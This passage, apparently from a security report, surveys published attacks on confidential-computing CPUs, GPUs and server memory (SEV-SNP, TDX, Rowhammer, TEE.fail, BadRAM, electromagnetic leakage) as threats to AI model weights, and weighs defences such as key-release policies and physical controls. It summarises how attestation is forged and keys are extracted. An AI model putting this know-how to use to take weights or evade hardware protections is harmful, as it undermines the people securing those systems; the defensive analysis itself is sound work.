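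The CPU is also harder to defend than the GPU, because the host must help run a CVM. The hypervisor supplies the CVM's memory, interrupts and description of the hardware, and host software helps configure the processor before any CVM starts. An attacker can try to manipulate each of these. The GPU, by contrast, hides nearly all its registers from the host in confidential mode.

The table lists attacks on AMD CPUs with SEV-SNP, taken from Shen and Qin's review. All assume that the attacker controls the host, and none requires opening the server's case.

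| Attack | Cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse (2025) | Poor coordination between the main cores and the Secure Processor while they set up the Reverse Map Table | The host controls the table's initial contents and can tamper with CVMs |
| Fabricked (2026) | The host can misconfigure the network inside the CPU that routes memory requests | The host bypasses SEV-SNP's protection |
| CacheWarp (2024) | A faulty instruction for discarding cached data | The host undoes changes that a CVM has made to its own data |
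| StackWarp (2026) | Poor synchronisation between logical cores that share hardware | The host corrupts a CVM's data or redirects its program |
| EntrySign (2025) | Weak cryptography in the check on microcode updates | The host loads microcode of its own |
| Heckler and WeSee (2024) | The host can send interrupts to a running CVM | The host misuses the guest kernel's own interrupt handlers |
| BadAML (2025) | Attestation does not measure code in the hardware description that the host supplies | The host runs its own code in the guest kernel |

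Several of these attacks change what the CVM does without directly decrypting its memory. This is enough to steal a model, because a CVM running the attacker's code can read the model's weights and send them out.

### Settings that the host controls at start-up

SEV-SNP relies on the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of every page of physical memory. The table must exist before the first CVM starts, and both the Secure Processor and the main cores, which run the host's software, take part in setting it up. RMPocalypse exploits a gap in this shared setup process. If the host controls the table's first entries, SEV-SNP checks later memory accesses against records that the attacker wrote.

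Fabricked works one level lower, in the CPU's internal network, which AMD calls the Data Fabric. This network decides where a core's memory reads and writes go. The host can change this routing while the server starts, before SEV-SNP's protection is in place.

An administrator has to prepare either attack before the CVM starts, which is not very difficult because they decide when the server restarts. The attestation report would not directly reveal this preparation, because it contains hashes of the guest's software and the CPU's firmware versions, but not the contents of the table or the routing settings.

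AMD responded to these two attacks, as well as to CacheWarp, StackWarp and EntrySign, with firmware or microcode updates that carry higher security version numbers. A key service that requires the new versions will not release keys to a server where the administrator has not installed the update. This defence works only if the administrator cannot fake the version number.

### Code and signals from the host

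The host describes a virtual machine's hardware in ACPI tables, a standard format that can contain small programs as well as data. The virtual machine's kernel runs these programs. BadAML, by Takekoshi and colleagues, showed that a malicious host can use one of these programs to put its own code into the kernel. The attack does not change the image hash, because the tables are not part of the image.

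Shen and Qin recommend AMD's virtual machine privilege levels, which divide a CVM into layers. A small security program in the most privileged layer can store secrets that the guest's kernel cannot read. This would protect a signing key stored in that layer, but not weights that the kernel can access. A better defense for a model server would be an image that accepts only known ACPI tables, just as it should ignore accounts and scripts from the host.

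Heckler and WeSee use interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop its current work and run a handler. A host normally delivers many kinds of interrupt to its virtual machines, and a false one can start a handler at a moment when the kernel doesn't expect it. Asad and colleagues describe three defences:

- With restricted injection, the host can send only one signal, which tells the guest that something has happened. The guest then decides what to do.
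- With alternate injection, the controls for interrupts are in encrypted memory that only the CVM's most privileged layer can change.
- With Secure AVIC, which only recent AMD processors have, the guest lists the interrupts it accepts and the hardware blocks the rest.

The first two are optional, so the deployer has to build an image that uses them. With all three, the host still controls when a signal arrives.

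### The root seed of AMD's Milan processors

Milan, AMD's third generation of EPYC server processors, was the first to support SEV-SNP. Each chip stores a 32-byte secret, the root seed, in fuses, which can be set only once. The chip uses this seed to derive the key that signs attestation reports.

AMD designed this derivation so that old firmware could not pass itself off as new. In simplified form, the root seed is S₂₅₅, and the chip computes a seed for each lower version number by hashing:

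Sᵥ₋₁ = H(Sᵥ)

Firmware of version v receives only Sᵥ. If version 3 has a flaw that version 20 fixes, an administrator can reinstall version 3, take it over and learn S₃. To sign a report as version 20, they would need S₂₀, which they could derive from S₃ only by reversing the hash 17 times, and that is infeasible. A key service that requires version 20 is therefore safe from flaws in version 3, provided that no software can reach S₂₅₅.

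Shen and Qin reached it by combining two flaws. The first, which they call MilanLaunchy, let them run their own code on the Secure Processor. Milan's permanent start-up code checks AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware but does not check the program after decrypting it, and all Milan chips use the same key to protect this step. AMD had acknowledged the flaw in 2021 without giving technical details.

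The second flaw, BadFuse, is that AMD's factory settings let firmware write to the fuses that hold the root seed, although firmware cannot read the seed after start-up. Shen and Qin found two independent ways to recover the whole seed using this write access. With the seed, they could sign reports for any version, including versions that AMD has not yet released.

Shen and Qin tested the attack on EPYC 7413 processors and installed their firmware through the server's management controller. An attacker needs root access to the host and the ability to rewrite the motherboard's flash chip and restart the machine, all of which a host administrator normally has. Another team had obtained the same secret in 2021 by disturbing the chip's voltage, but that normally requires opening the case. Shen and Qin have published working code, so an attacker no longer has to repeat their research.

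The researchers reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on January 6, 2026. AMD asked them to keep it secret until May 12, when AMD published a security notice. They reported BadFuse on April 8. AMD replied three weeks later that no action was necessary, because an attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which relies on a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

AMD's reply is unconvincing because the older flaw still exists on every Milan chip. In 2021, AMD stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the version number, so Asad and colleagues describe the first step of the attack as patched. But nobody can change the start-up code in a finished chip, and Milan cannot refuse an old bootloader, so an administrator can put the vulnerable version back at any time. The 2021 fix relied on the hash chain to make old firmware useless for forging reports, and BadFuse removes that protection.

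### When a Milan server reports itself as updated

A key service that receives a report appearing to come from an updated Milan server cannot tell whether such a server produced it. The attacker may have used a stolen signing key to write the report on a laptop, with a valid signature, a current version number and a genuine AMD certificate. The attacker could then obtain the weight key without starting a CVM.

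The key service can guard against forged reports by rejecting every certificate from the Milan family. AMD signs each chip's certificate with an intermediate key that belongs to one processor family, and the Milan seed does not let an attacker forge a certificate for another family. Raising the minimum version or checking the processor model in the report doesn't help, because the attacker controls both values.

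Other remedies are weaker:

- A list of approved chips excludes seeds stolen from other people's servers, including second-hand machines that an attacker bought for the purpose. It does not exclude the administrator of a server on the list.
- AMD can revoke the certificate of a single chip, but only after someone discovers that its seed has leaked. The theft takes place on a machine that the thief controls.
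- AMD's notice recommends rewriting the flash chip with official firmware. This helps an owner who suspects that a previous owner or supplier tampered with the server, but an administrator can simply replace the firmware again.

Some cloud companies sign reports with the VLEK instead of the chip's own key. AMD provides the VLEK so that reports do not identify individual chips. Shen and Qin say the VLEK has the same security as the chip's own key, because that key protects it on its way to the server. Deployers who rent Milan servers should not treat the VLEK as a way around the problem.

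On newer AMD processors with Zen 4 and Zen 5 cores, the signed part of the firmware includes a hash of the decrypted program, which blocks MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan, so their work does not show whether the newer chips protect their fuses against writing. If the fuses are unprotected, one new flaw that lets an attacker run code on the Secure Processor could have the same result. The evidence justifies excluding Milan from any deployment meant to keep weights from the host's administrators, but not excluding newer AMD processors.

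### Intel TDX

TDX gives a host administrator similar opportunities. The hypervisor still decides when the CVM runs, and attestation still depends on secrets inside the processor. Gu and colleagues cite four works on weaknesses in TDX, compared with eight for SEV-SNP. One is a security review by Google from 2023, and the other three describe attacks that observe a CVM while it runs:

- TDXdown (2024) interrupts the CVM so often that it runs one instruction at a time, or counts how many instructions it runs.
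- TDXploit (2025) adds new ways to run a CVM step by step and to observe its use of the CPU's caches.
- TELESCOPE (2026) leaks data that TDX encrypts by reading the performance counters of a neighbouring core.

An administrator can learn a secret by counting a program's instructions if the secret affects which instructions run. Suppose a cryptographic library runs ten extra instructions whenever a bit of its private key is 1. An administrator who counts the instructions for each bit can recover the key, even though the memory holding it is encrypted. The usual remedy is to write the library so that it runs the same instructions and uses the same memory addresses whatever the key is.

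Such attacks are much better suited to stealing keys than weights. The weight key has 256 bits, while a terabyte of weights has 8 trillion. A program that decrypts or copies weights also normally runs the same instructions whatever their values. The private key that the CVM uses to receive the weight key is a more likely target. If the CVM creates a new key pair for each request and uses it once, an attacker gets only one chance to measure it.

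Similar attacks exist for AMD processors. SEV-Step runs a CVM one instruction at a time, and CounterSEVeillance uses performance counters. Gu and colleagues say that flaws in both makers' products require prompt firmware and microcode updates. On Intel servers, the release policy enforces these updates by requiring an "UpToDate" status.

Neither review cites a software attack that extracts Intel's signing keys. Shen and Qin describe the TEE.fail attack, which did extract them from a TDX machine but required a probe attached to the memory bus. The chip's main signing secret is therefore safer from software attacks on Intel than on Milan. However, TDX reports pass through the Quoting Enclave, a protected program on the host's own CPU, so a flaw that exposes this program's memory could also expose a signing key.

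The other causes in the AMD table are worth checking on Intel too. TDX records the firmware's data and settings in register RTMR 0. A deployer should find out whether that record includes the ACPI tables on its platform and, if so, compare the register with an approved value.

TDX's shorter list of published attacks is weak evidence that it is safer. SEV-SNP has been available for longer, and AMD published part of its Secure Processor's source code in 2023, which makes flaws easier for outsiders to find. The published attacks are a good reason to avoid Milan, but they are not enough to decide between TDX and a current AMD processor.

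### Timing between GPUs and page migration

Several studies from 2026 attack GPUs directly, but none of the experiments described here used confidential mode. The studies also assume an attacker other than the host administrator, usually another customer on the same server or a program on the same GPU.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, studied two customers with separate GPUs on a shared host. Both GPUs use the CPU's memory, so one customer can detect the other's transfers when their own slow down. On servers with RTX PRO Blackwell cards, they used this to estimate the length of a language model's answers and, for some models, whether it had refused a request. They ran attacker and victim as ordinary processes, containers and user accounts, not in CVMs.

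This channel does not leak weights, and it is of little use to a host administrator, who can already see the size and timing of transfers in the bounce buffers. Song and colleagues found no signal when data passed through an ordinary bounce buffer. Confidential mode also transfers data through bounce buffers, so it might block the channel, but that would need to be tested.

The same channel could be more useful to malicious software inside a CVM. Two cooperating programs on different GPUs exchanged 20 bits per second almost without errors. At that rate, one program could send the weight key to the other in 13 seconds, bypassing any limit on the network, but sending a terabyte of weights would take more than 12,000 years. Placing customers on separate memory controllers almost eliminated the signal.

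*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) examines NVIDIA's GH200, which joins an Arm-based CPU to a Hopper GPU. The GH200 has counters that track how often the GPU uses data in CPU memory, and it moves frequently used data closer to the GPU. All customers share these counters, even when NVIDIA's partitioning feature divides the GPU between them. One customer could identify which language model another was running and estimate the length of the text the model processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

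NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. The researchers object that the attack does not need a shared link. More important for the protected servers discussed here, the researchers attacked containers that shared one GPU driver. In confidential mode, each CVM has its own driver and normally at least one whole GPU.

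### Rowhammer on GPUs

Rowhammer is a flaw in memory chips. If a program reads one row of memory cells often enough, charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. This lets the program change data it has no permission to write.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Rowhammer to change the tables that control which GPU memory a program may use. An ordinary program could then read and write all of the GPU's memory, including the weights of a language model that another program was running. The researchers then gained root access to the host. They used an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and switched off error correction, as two cloud companies do by default on such cards. After they reported the attack in November 2025, NVIDIA said it might update its security notice on Rowhammer.

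Error correction makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. It can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. *GPUThor* (2026) describes a more intensive attack on four GDDR6 cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With error correction on, the attack produced 387 double flips and two undetected triple flips. The double flips were also usable, because the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop after it detects one, and the attacker's program can use the altered data in that time.

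These results show a risk to anyone who runs valuable models on shared workstation cards, but they are much weaker evidence of a risk to an H100 or B200. Those GPUs use HBM, and Lin and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with HBM. The lack of a demonstration doesn't prove that they are safe, and NVIDIA's own notice suggests that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected.

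The attacker also has to run a program on the GPU. In confidential mode, the CVM controls what runs there, so the host administrator would first have to get into the CVM, where there are easier ways to copy the weights. The risk is greater if a service lets customers run their own GPU programs alongside a valuable model.

The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition is a special case because it supports confidential mode but keeps its memory chips outside the GPU package. Its memory traffic is encrypted, which might make it harder for an attacker to turn a flipped bit into a useful change, but neither paper tested this.

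### Updates and the release policy

Most of the CPU attacks have a fix, but the host administrator usually installs it. The deployer therefore has to withhold the key until attestation confirms the fix is in place. AMD's current report format includes several fields that a key service can check, which Asad and colleagues describe in detail.

| Field or certificate | What to require | Reason |
|---|---|---|
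| Reported version | At least the version with the latest fixes | The signing key depends on this version, while the separate "current" version can be newer |
| Mitigation vectors | The entry for each fix that matters | New firmware can be present while a particular fix is inactive |
| Ciphertext hiding | On | It stops the host from looking for patterns in encrypted memory |
| Page swapping | Off | Hosts have moved pages around to provoke such patterns |
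| Processor family in the certificate | A family other than Milan | Anyone with a Milan chip's seed can forge all the fields above |

Not every processor offers all of these. Ciphertext hiding, for example, needs a recent chip, which is another reason to choose newer CPUs. Milan's successors also encrypt memory with 256-bit keys instead of Milan's 128-bit keys, although none of the attacks here broke the encryption.

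No policy can prevent a CVM that already holds the weights from staying on vulnerable firmware, so a deployer should plan to restart its servers when a serious fix appears.

The other limit is the time before a fix becomes public. AMD kept MilanLaunchy secret for 126 days after Shen and Qin reported it, partly because it also affected a line of workstation processors. During that time, deployers did not know that anyone had turned the 2021 flaw into a working attack. Someone who discovers a flaw and tells nobody can use it for longer, so even a fully updated server still needs the limits on outgoing data and the division of roles among staff.

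### Accelerators that do not trust the CPU

A more thorough solution is to remove the CPU from the trusted computing base. Thiergart and colleagues criticise Blackwell's dependence on the CPU, which makes every flaw in SEV-SNP or TDX a flaw in the protection of the GPU as well. Their draft SL5 standard sets out what an accelerator should do for itself:

- It proves its identity and settings with a key from the factory, and accelerators that work together check each other without relying on the host.
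- It keeps its keys in a dedicated component that the host cannot reach.
- It runs only signed code.
- It blocks the host from its memory before decrypting anything there, and restores access only after encrypting the results.
- It encrypts everything it sends to other accelerators.

The draft also requires protection against physical tampering wherever data is in plaintext. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop, so AI companies have to approach chip makers while a new chip is still being designed.

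Researchers at Huawei and ETH Zurich have built a prototype that meets part of this list. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, objected that NVIDIA's design needs a protected environment on the CPU. In a closely related design, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, in *GUARDAIN*, trust only the neural processing unit (NPU), a type of AI accelerator. They modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, without changing its hardware, so that it works as follows:

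1. The NPU proves which firmware it is running and sets up separate encrypted channels with the owner of the model and the owner of the data.
2. The host copies the encrypted model and data into the NPU's memory.
3. The NPU removes the host's access to that memory and then decrypts the contents.
4. The NPU checks the list of tasks that make up the model. Otherwise, the host could add a task that copies the weights back to it.
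5. The NPU runs the model, encrypts the results and gives the host access to the memory again.

With this design, a forged AMD report would not give an attacker the weight key, because no CPU receives it. With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, the prototype ran only 0.91% slower on a model with 125 million weights and 0.028% slower on one with 8 billion.

The tests covered models of up to 13 billion weights, so the evidence does not yet extend to the largest models. One Ascend 910A has 32 GB of memory, and a frontier model needs many chips, which is why the SL5 draft calls for accelerators to check each other and encrypt the links between them. The prototype also serves only one customer at a time, and its threat model excludes side channels.

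The owner of the weights would still have to trust the NPU's maker and firmware, which includes a small Linux system. A flaw there would expose the model, just as a flaw in a CPU does today. But the owner would depend on only one chip and its firmware, instead of two chips, their firmware and a complete guest operating system.

Dhar and colleagues say their approach would also suit GPUs. Only NVIDIA could apply it to NVIDIA's GPUs, since the firmware is closed and the hardware runs only versions the company has signed. For now, the practical choice for an owner of Hopper or Blackwell GPUs is a current Intel or AMD processor, with a key service that rejects AMD's Milan processors and releases the key only once every relevant update is installed.

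## Administrators who can touch the hardware

A data-centre technician who replaces faulty memory modules can also fit an interposer between the CPU and its memory to record or alter the signals. If the same person controls the host's software, they can defeat protections that withstand either kind of access alone. The most serious result so far is the theft of attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

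An administrator who controls the host but has no physical access to it can read only the data that the chips expose to software. AMD's ciphertext hiding, for example, stops the hypervisor from reading a CVM's encrypted memory. But the ciphertext still travels over the wires between the CPU and the memory modules, where an administrator with physical access can install an interposer to record it.

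Physical access alone also has limits. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked Intel servers that need at least eight memory modules, but their interposer could monitor only one of 16 memory channels. They had to modify the host's operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel and to control when the protected program ran.

### Why equal ciphertexts give away keys

Intel and AMD encrypt server memory with a method called AES-XTS. The ciphertext depends on the key K, the address a and the data P, and on nothing else:

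C = E(K, a, P)

The encryption is therefore deterministic. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the bus twice. For example, a program in a CVM might write the digits of a secret code to one address, one after another.

| Step | Secret digit | Ciphertext on the bus (invented values) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | A9 41 … |
| 2 | 3 | 4C 07 … |
| 3 | 7 | A9 41 … |
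| 4 | 7 | A9 41 … |

An observer without the key learns that the first, third and fourth digits are equal. If the observer can also get the program to write digits they already know, they can record the ciphertext for each of the ten digits and use that list to decode others. Encryption on the PCIe link prevents this by using a new initialisation vector for every message, so the four ciphertexts would all differ.

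AES works on 16-byte blocks, which have 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to list, so the method works only where a block can have few values. Cryptographic programs often create this situation. To sign a message, a program may process its private key a few bits at a time and look up each group of bits in a small table. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit key takes 64 lookups. An observer who can recognise the 16 entries by their ciphertext can read the key four bits at a time. Running the same instructions for every key does not prevent this, because the data itself reveals the key.

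The danger to the model comes from the keys, because its weights are a much poorer target. Each block holds eight 16-bit weights, so blocks rarely repeat, and the CVM writes each block only while loading the model. An observer might notice long runs of zeros.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik published TEE.fail, the first interposer attack on DDR5, the memory in current servers. They used second-hand electronics and an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain on protected hardware.

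On Intel, the researchers attacked the Provisioning Certification Enclave, an Intel program that holds a key Intel has certified for the machine. It uses this key to approve the signing key of the Quoting Enclave, another Intel program on the same CPU, which signs attestation reports. The researchers observed the Provisioning Certification Enclave perform a single signing operation, matched the ciphertexts to a table and recovered its key. They could then approve their own signing keys and sign any report they liked, on any computer. The Ritual engineer writes that they forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, which passed verification as "UpToDate".

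The researchers then defeated NVIDIA's attestation without compromising the GPU. They forged a CPU report for a CVM that did not exist and used a genuine GPU report from another computer. In their tests, two applications, one that hosts programming notebooks and one that provides a chat interface to a language model, passed attestation while running without any protection.

A key service that accepted these reports would send the weight key to an ordinary program under the attacker's control, and the sample release policy described earlier would not prevent it. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a connection to the key service. A developer should therefore accept key requests only from its production network and keep the encrypted file away from technicians.

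Better protection for Intel's signing programs would not be enough, because the same method works on other secrets. The researchers extracted a private key from a protected program on Secret Network, a blockchain, and used it to obtain the network's master key without needing an attestation key. The equivalent on a model server is the private key the CVM uses to receive the weight key. A fresh key pair for each request may not help against an interposer, because one operation was enough to reveal Intel's key.

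On an AMD Zen 5 server with ciphertext hiding, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a CVM. They do not report extracting AMD's attestation key. The attack therefore exposes secrets that the CVM handles on an AMD server, whereas on an Intel server it also exposes the key that can be used to forge attestation reports.

### BadRAM, WireTap and Battering RAM

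The BadRAM attack (2024) uses a memory module that reports a false size. The CPU then treats two addresses as separate when they lead to the same memory cells, so an attacker can reach protected data through the second. De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025), in *BadRAM*, estimate that the attack costs about $10 and requires one-time physical access to the module. They used it to break SEV-SNP's attestation. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the flaw as medium severity and warns that on some non-compliant modules an attacker needs only high-level software access. AMD's firmware now checks for duplicate addresses at start-up.

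WireTap (September 2025), the predecessor of TEE.fail, reads ciphertext from older DDR4 memory and extracts the attestation key of SGX, Intel's technology for protecting individual programs. Its interposer costs less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

Battering RAM, published on the same day, gets around the fix for BadRAM. Its interposer behaves normally during the start-up check, then redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). Researchers at KU Leuven built the device for less than €50. The university says it works on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory and leaves no trace. It names maintenance staff as one way an attacker could get access to the motherboard.

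| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | Result | Fix for existing machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | False attestation | Firmware check at start-up |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Attestation key | None |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory | None |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key; other keys inside CVMs | None |

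TEE.fail matters most to someone choosing a GPU server. Servers that offer TDX use DDR5, so the two DDR4 attacks do not apply to them directly. Those attacks are relevant to AMD's Milan generation, which a deployer should already have excluded.

### What the chip makers promise

In NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against basic physical attacks among the goals of confidential mode. They define this as ensuring that "interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code". They exclude "sophisticated" physical attacks but don't say what distinguishes them from basic ones.

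The evidence supports this claim for PCIe, where NVIDIA's encryption changes with every message, but contradicts it for DDR memory. NVIDIA leaves that memory to the CPU makers, who make no such promise. Intel says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and doesn't stop that person from changing data or restoring old data. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same of SEV-SNP and adds that AMD plans no mitigation. An attack that hobbyists can carry out for less than $1,000 is also hard to call sophisticated. A buyer should rely on the CPU maker's statement where it conflicts with NVIDIA's.

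Because of this exclusion, Intel did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It also told the TEE.fail researchers that no microcode update can change the encryption. An affected machine therefore keeps its "UpToDate" status, and a key-release policy that requires this status cannot filter it out.

The makers' argument is reasonable, because a data centre can stop strangers from opening its servers far more cheaply than a chip can be made to resist them. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, goes further in remarks that the Ritual engineer quotes. Glaze thinks that removing the host from the trusted boundary is the wrong aim, and that the technique is useful because it makes forcing a cloud company to hand over customers' data too expensive. A cloud company would also not order its staff to steal, because one whistleblower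 could ruin it. This is a good reason to trust a large cloud company as an organisation, but it offers little assurance against a bribed technician acting without the company's orders.

Two features of AMD's EPYC 9006 processors, code-named Venice, may help. AMD lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" but does not explain them. StorageReview reports that Venice also has Device Provenance, a manufacturing history that the chip can prove to a remote party. This would help a buyer check where a chip came from, but not what a technician did to the server afterwards. Before paying extra for these features, a deployer should ask AMD whether writing the same data twice to one address still produces the same ciphertext on the bus, and whether the CPU detects when someone restores old data.

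Intel has published a format called Platform Ownership Endorsement that lets a data-centre operator sign a statement that it controls a particular machine. The tools to use it had not shipped when the Ritual engineer assessed it. A key service could use the statement to reject reports from a server in somebody's workshop, but this would not protect against a technician inside the endorsed data centre, who works on the machines the statement covers.

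### Reading HBM directly

The weights sit in HBM as plaintext, so a technician who could tap it would need no key to read them. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) warn in *CloakLM* that hardware probing could recover the weights even in confidential mode. They infer this from the lack of encryption and did not probe an HBM chip.

Reading HBM directly is mechanically difficult because the attacker would have to open the GPU package without destroying the chip. An H100 has five stacks of HBM with 1,024 data connections each, while a DDR5 channel carries its data on 32. Collecting the whole model would require tapping thousands of tiny connections on a running GPU. None of the attacks above comes close to this, so direct reading of HBM is a minor concern for developers worried about a technician with a soldering iron, but a more serious one for those who expect a state's laboratories to target them.

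### Electromagnetic measurements

A chip gives off weak radio signals as it works, and these depend slightly on the data it processes. An attacker who knows the inputs to a model can try several guesses for a weight, predict how the signal should vary between inputs for each guess, and compare the predictions with recordings of the signal, which the correct guess should match best.

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, tried this on two GPUs. The first was a Jetson Orin Nano, a small module for devices such as robots. With a probe directly over the bare chip, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. They chose inputs that were mostly zero, so each result depended on a single 8-bit weight. Combining several moments from each recording reduced the number of recordings needed for one weight to about 10,000.

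The second GPU was an RTX 4090, a gaming card, running a language model with about a billion weights. The antenna stood 100 cm away behind glass. Horvath and colleagues assumed the attacker already knew seven weights, and they tried to find the eighth, which had 5,106 possible values. They did this once in each of three matrices and made 2 million recordings. The correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

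This method is far from able to recover the weights of a large model. If the attacker does not know the neighbouring weights, finding one weight takes up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) guesses, and a frontier model has up to a few trillion weights. The attacker would also have to hold part of the calculation constant, which the design of language models makes very hard. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the signal at a distance is not yet practical. They did not test an H100 or B200, and a rack of GPUs working at once would probably add a lot of noise.

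Developers who adapt an open model have more reason to follow this research. LoRA, a common technique, leaves the public weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so a thief has far fewer to recover. The signals also show how many tokens a model generates. Metal shielding would block measurements taken from a distance, but not those taken by someone who can place a probe on the chip.

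### CloakLM and its use of the TunneLs paper

CloakLM is a software layer that scrambles the arrangement of model weights in GPU memory. Serving programs normally store weights in long continuous stretches, in layer order, which helps a thief turn a raw copy of the memory into a working model. Jain and colleagues modified the popular serving program vLLM to load the layers in random order, scatter each tensor over separate 2-megabyte pages, and fill the PCIe link with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it. The GPU's address tables still point to the right pages, so the model's answers do not change.

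They tested it on L40S cards with models of 8 to 30 billion weights:

- Without CloakLM, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time.
- The share of memory in continuous stretches fell from over 90% to below 3%.
- Copying 48 GB over PCIe took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds. At the slower rate, a terabyte would still take only about three hours.
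- Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, and scattering the pages took 1.5 to 3 seconds. Answers were no slower afterwards.

The test of CloakLM's defense against eavesdropping on the PCIe link used simulated traffic rather than recorded traffic. A small image classifier rebuilt from this traffic was right about 90% of the time without CloakLM and about 50% of the time with it, which is no better than guessing.

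CloakLM assumes that the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers are trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against a host administrator. It could at most hinder a technician who reads the hardware without controlling the software. Jain and colleagues describe it as an addition to confidential computing, but the L40S has no confidential mode. They also describe the L40S's memory as HBM, but it is GDDR6.

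They misdescribe one of the attacks they set out to stop. They credit *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) with showing that an outside host can copy a GPU's memory at high speed through idle PCIe capacity. The paper instead describes a covert channel in NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which divides one GPU among several customers. Zhang and colleagues found that the parts still share a cache of address translations, and that a program in one part can signal to a program in another by slowing this cache down. The channel needs a cooperating program on the victim's side and carried up to 31 kilobits per second, a rate at which sending a terabyte would take about eight years.

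Zhang and colleagues copied GPU memory, but only as a research tool, with a modified driver on a machine they controlled. On the GPUs they studied, the copies included the tables that record where each page is, and the researchers could easily extract them. A thief with a complete copy could probably do the same and put CloakLM's scattered pages back in order. Jain and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses these tables, so their results show only that CloakLM stops thieves who don't use them.

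### Physical safeguards and their cost

Large cloud companies keep strangers away from their servers. The Ritual engineer says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. The engineer thinks an interposer attack is conspicuous because someone has to bring in the equipment, fit it and collect the data. A technician is less conspicuous than an outsider, because carrying memory modules and opening servers is part of the job.

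The most direct remedy against such an insider is to separate the two powers that TEE.fail combines, so that technicians have no administrator accounts on the hosts and host administrators have no access to the racks. A technician may still be able to start a server from their own drive, and attestation will not reveal this because the host's operating system is outside the trusted boundary. The company should therefore lock the start-up settings and keep the management controller's passwords from technicians, although someone with enough time alone at the machine may get past both.

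Escorts reduce that time. The attack takes about 15 minutes, so the escort has to stay for the whole job and know what the inside of the server should look like. Another option is to forbid technicians to open servers in the racks. They would swap the whole machine, and a separate team would repair it in a workshop after the key service had removed its chips from the approved list. On Intel machines, a factory reset gives the platform a new identity. If the key service then approves only the new identity, a key stolen during the repair becomes useless.

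Fitting an interposer normally requires switching the server off, which also erases the weights from memory. The server must then request the weight key again, and the key service can refuse. Numbered seals, camera footage and a switch that detects an opened case can all inform that decision. After an unexplained power cut or an opened case, the service should withhold the key until two people have inspected the machine. The rule must also cover idle servers, because an attestation key from any approved machine is enough to obtain the weight key.

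A lasting solution requires different memory encryption. A counter that changes with every write would make the same data encrypt differently each time, so the dictionary would no longer work. An authentication tag would expose altered data. The CPU would also have to protect the counters, usually with a hash tree, or an attacker could restore an old block together with its old counter and tag. Chuang and colleagues point out that Intel's earlier SGX for PCs avoided deterministic encryption, but covered at most 512 megabytes. Intel switched to deterministic encryption on servers to protect up to a terabyte.

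Some measures offer partial protection. Intel says a cryptographic integrity mode on its 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode adds a short check value to each block but does not stop anyone from reading ciphertext, so TEE.fail still works. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes a way to detect tampering on the memory bus with less overhead, but does not address electromagnetic and power measurements. De Meulemeester and Wilke name memory built into the processor package as the other thorough remedy, though its size is fixed and limited.

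Deployers can also protect their own cryptographic code by mixing a fresh random number into each secret before writing it to memory. This protects the private key used to receive the weight key, but not the Intel programs that sign attestation reports.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Locked racks, guards and cameras | Entry without a reason | Included in the price at large cloud companies; building work and staff elsewhere |
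| Escorted work | Tampering alone | The second person's time: 20 repairs of 45 minutes take 15 hours a day |
| Swapping whole servers | Opening an approved server unobserved | Spare machines: two for every 100 servers add 2% to the hardware budget |
| Inspection before key release | Using a server after tampering | Downtime after every unexplained power cut |
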